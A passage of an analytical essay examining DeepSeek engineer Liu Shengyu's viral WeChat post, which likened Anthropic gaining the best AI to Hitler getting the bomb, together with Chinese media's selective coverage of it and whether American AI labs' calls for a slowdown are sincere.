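Zhang writes that, until recently, Chinese technologists believed that utopian hopes and business sense united them with their American colleagues. Now they are furious to discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. So the technologists, unlike the analysts, believe Americans have real convictions, but they see those convictions as little more than hostility to China.

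Her main example is Liu Shengyu, who writes kernels for DeepSeek, the small programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. Early on 14 September 2026, less than two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Liu posted an essay on his personal WeChat account, roughly titled "I have to bury my talent in yesterday". He spent most of it mourning his craft. He expected AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year, and compared himself to a master knitter who has to start using a knitting machine.

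At the end he imagined that advanced AI could lead either to communism, with abundance for everyone, or to the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game in which giant corporations control almost everything. He asked readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic held the best AI forever. He trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to supply it cheaply and openly to all. He admitted that he was exaggerating, but wrote that Anthropic getting the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

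The comparison is ugly, and Zhang rightly says so. But Liu's accusation against Anthropic was different from the Global Times's. He feared a private company with too much power, which is close to the reverse of seeing the company as a tool of US government policy. He didn't mention the US government, export controls or the containment of China. Zhang's broader claim, that engineers are starting to see "nothing more than anti-Chinese ideology" in American AI, goes beyond what Liu wrote.

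杨 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议* that the post had more than 100,000 reads on WeChat and ranked first on Zhihu's list of popular topics. Zhang found the comments overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" or "barely human". The comments show that people can say such things in public and get approval, but not how many engineers agree. Angry readers are more likely to comment, and many people may have opened the post because it was about losing their jobs.

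In a follow-up note on 15 September, Liu complained that most readers had focused on his last section. He wrote that he had not meant to stress Anthropic's faults and that he spoke only for himself. But he stood by the ideal, and still hoped that DeepSeek or another open company would build the most powerful AI before "certain companies" did.

His post is some evidence of hardening. An engineer at one of China's best-known labs attacked an American competitor by name, and as of 18 September, according to Zhang, DeepSeek had not asked him to take the post down. But Liu also said in the follow-up that he had never much liked Anthropic, so his opinion may not have changed. In that case, the change is that he published it and found so many sympathetic readers.

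Chinese media then did to Liu what they had done to Amodei, and gave their readers several different posts:

- 凤凰网's *DeepSeek工程师发文引热议，算子天才也在思考“转业”* (2026), from the news site Phoenix, praised his sincerity and contrasted it with American talk of extinction, without mentioning his attack on Anthropic.
- Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year*, an English report from a state-owned group, was entirely about programming jobs.
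- 字母榜's *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*, a technology column, presented the post as a rebuttal of the American call for a slowdown, which Liu never mentioned.
- 龙, in *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏*, reprinted the post for Wall Street News with the attack on Anthropic, but without an aside in which Liu joked that writing more about communism might not get past the censors.

Wall Street News is the site that cut the paragraph on the Communist Party from Amodei's essay, though Liu may have removed the aside himself. Liu later said he had written it because he didn't know enough to judge communism, not because censorship was strict. An American who read only the Yicai report would not have known that Liu had compared Anthropic to Hitler, much as a Chinese reader of a cut translation would not know what Amodei thinks of the party.

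Phoenix also cited a survey of young people in China and the United States. About 46 per cent of the Chinese respondents said the biggest risk was that people would lose their own abilities by relying too much on AI. That may help to explain why some Chinese readers, who worry more about overreliance than catastrophe, think American chief executives are insincere when they warn of catastrophe while selling the product.

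### When belief is also good business

The usual objection to the sincere-belief explanation is that Amodei's convictions suit his company, as they often do. But Liu's suit his employer equally well. Zimubang (字母榜), the publisher of the technology column, described a "perfect overlap" between Liu's ideals and DeepSeek's business model, which uses open models to compete with closed ones, but it didn't conclude that he was pretending. According to 凤凰网, he had also turned down doctoral places at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon partly for financial reasons, so he isn't indifferent to money. People often end up working for companies whose interests match their beliefs, and being paid for those beliefs doesn't make them false or insincere.

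The column was less generous to the American labs. It listed several possible motives for their call to slow down: they wanted influence over regulation, their growth had reached a limit, or they had seen something alarming that they couldn't easily talk about. It pointed out that none of them had slowed down, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. It concluded that "we must slow down" was public relations.

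Judging by conduct is the right approach, but continuing to build AI is consistent with both sincere belief and business motives. Liu wrote that if he stopped working, other companies' models would still advance and replace him, so he had to join the arms race. Amodei could say the same about Anthropic, and he proposed that companies slow down together. 字母榜 accepted this reasoning from Liu, an engineer, but dismissed it from Amodei, a chief executive.

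More useful evidence would come from choices that Anthropic can make alone and that cost it money, such as its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. In the interview 虎嗅 relayed, Amodei said the delay had caused Anthropic a clear commercial loss. That is some evidence of sincerity, but the loss is his own account, the decision brought enormous publicity, and Anthropic released a public version within about two months. The company's decision to drop its promise to pause training is some evidence against sincerity. A company can honestly give up a promise it has come to think is useless, but if its motive were commercial, we would expect it to drop an expensive promise when competition got tougher.

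Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised 81.3 billion dollars, a world record, according to a profile on the Chinese business site TMTPost. If Amodei's warnings were mainly advertising for the share sale, they should now become rarer or milder. Two weeks is too short to tell, and a listed company still benefits from a high share price. The profile came from Zimubang, which had dismissed the slowdown call in September but now called Amodei the "pathfinder" of AI, so Chinese technology media had not simply turned against him.

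None of this would settle whether he is sincere about China, because his belief and his company's interest both favour chip controls. Anthropic would have little commercial reason to keep lobbying for them if Beijing offered it a profitable licence to sell Claude in China, or if Chinese models stopped taking customers from it abroad. If he believes the Communist Party must not have the most powerful AI, he would carry on anyway. That would make him harder for Beijing to deal with than a company seeking only protection from competitors, because Beijing could offer him little.
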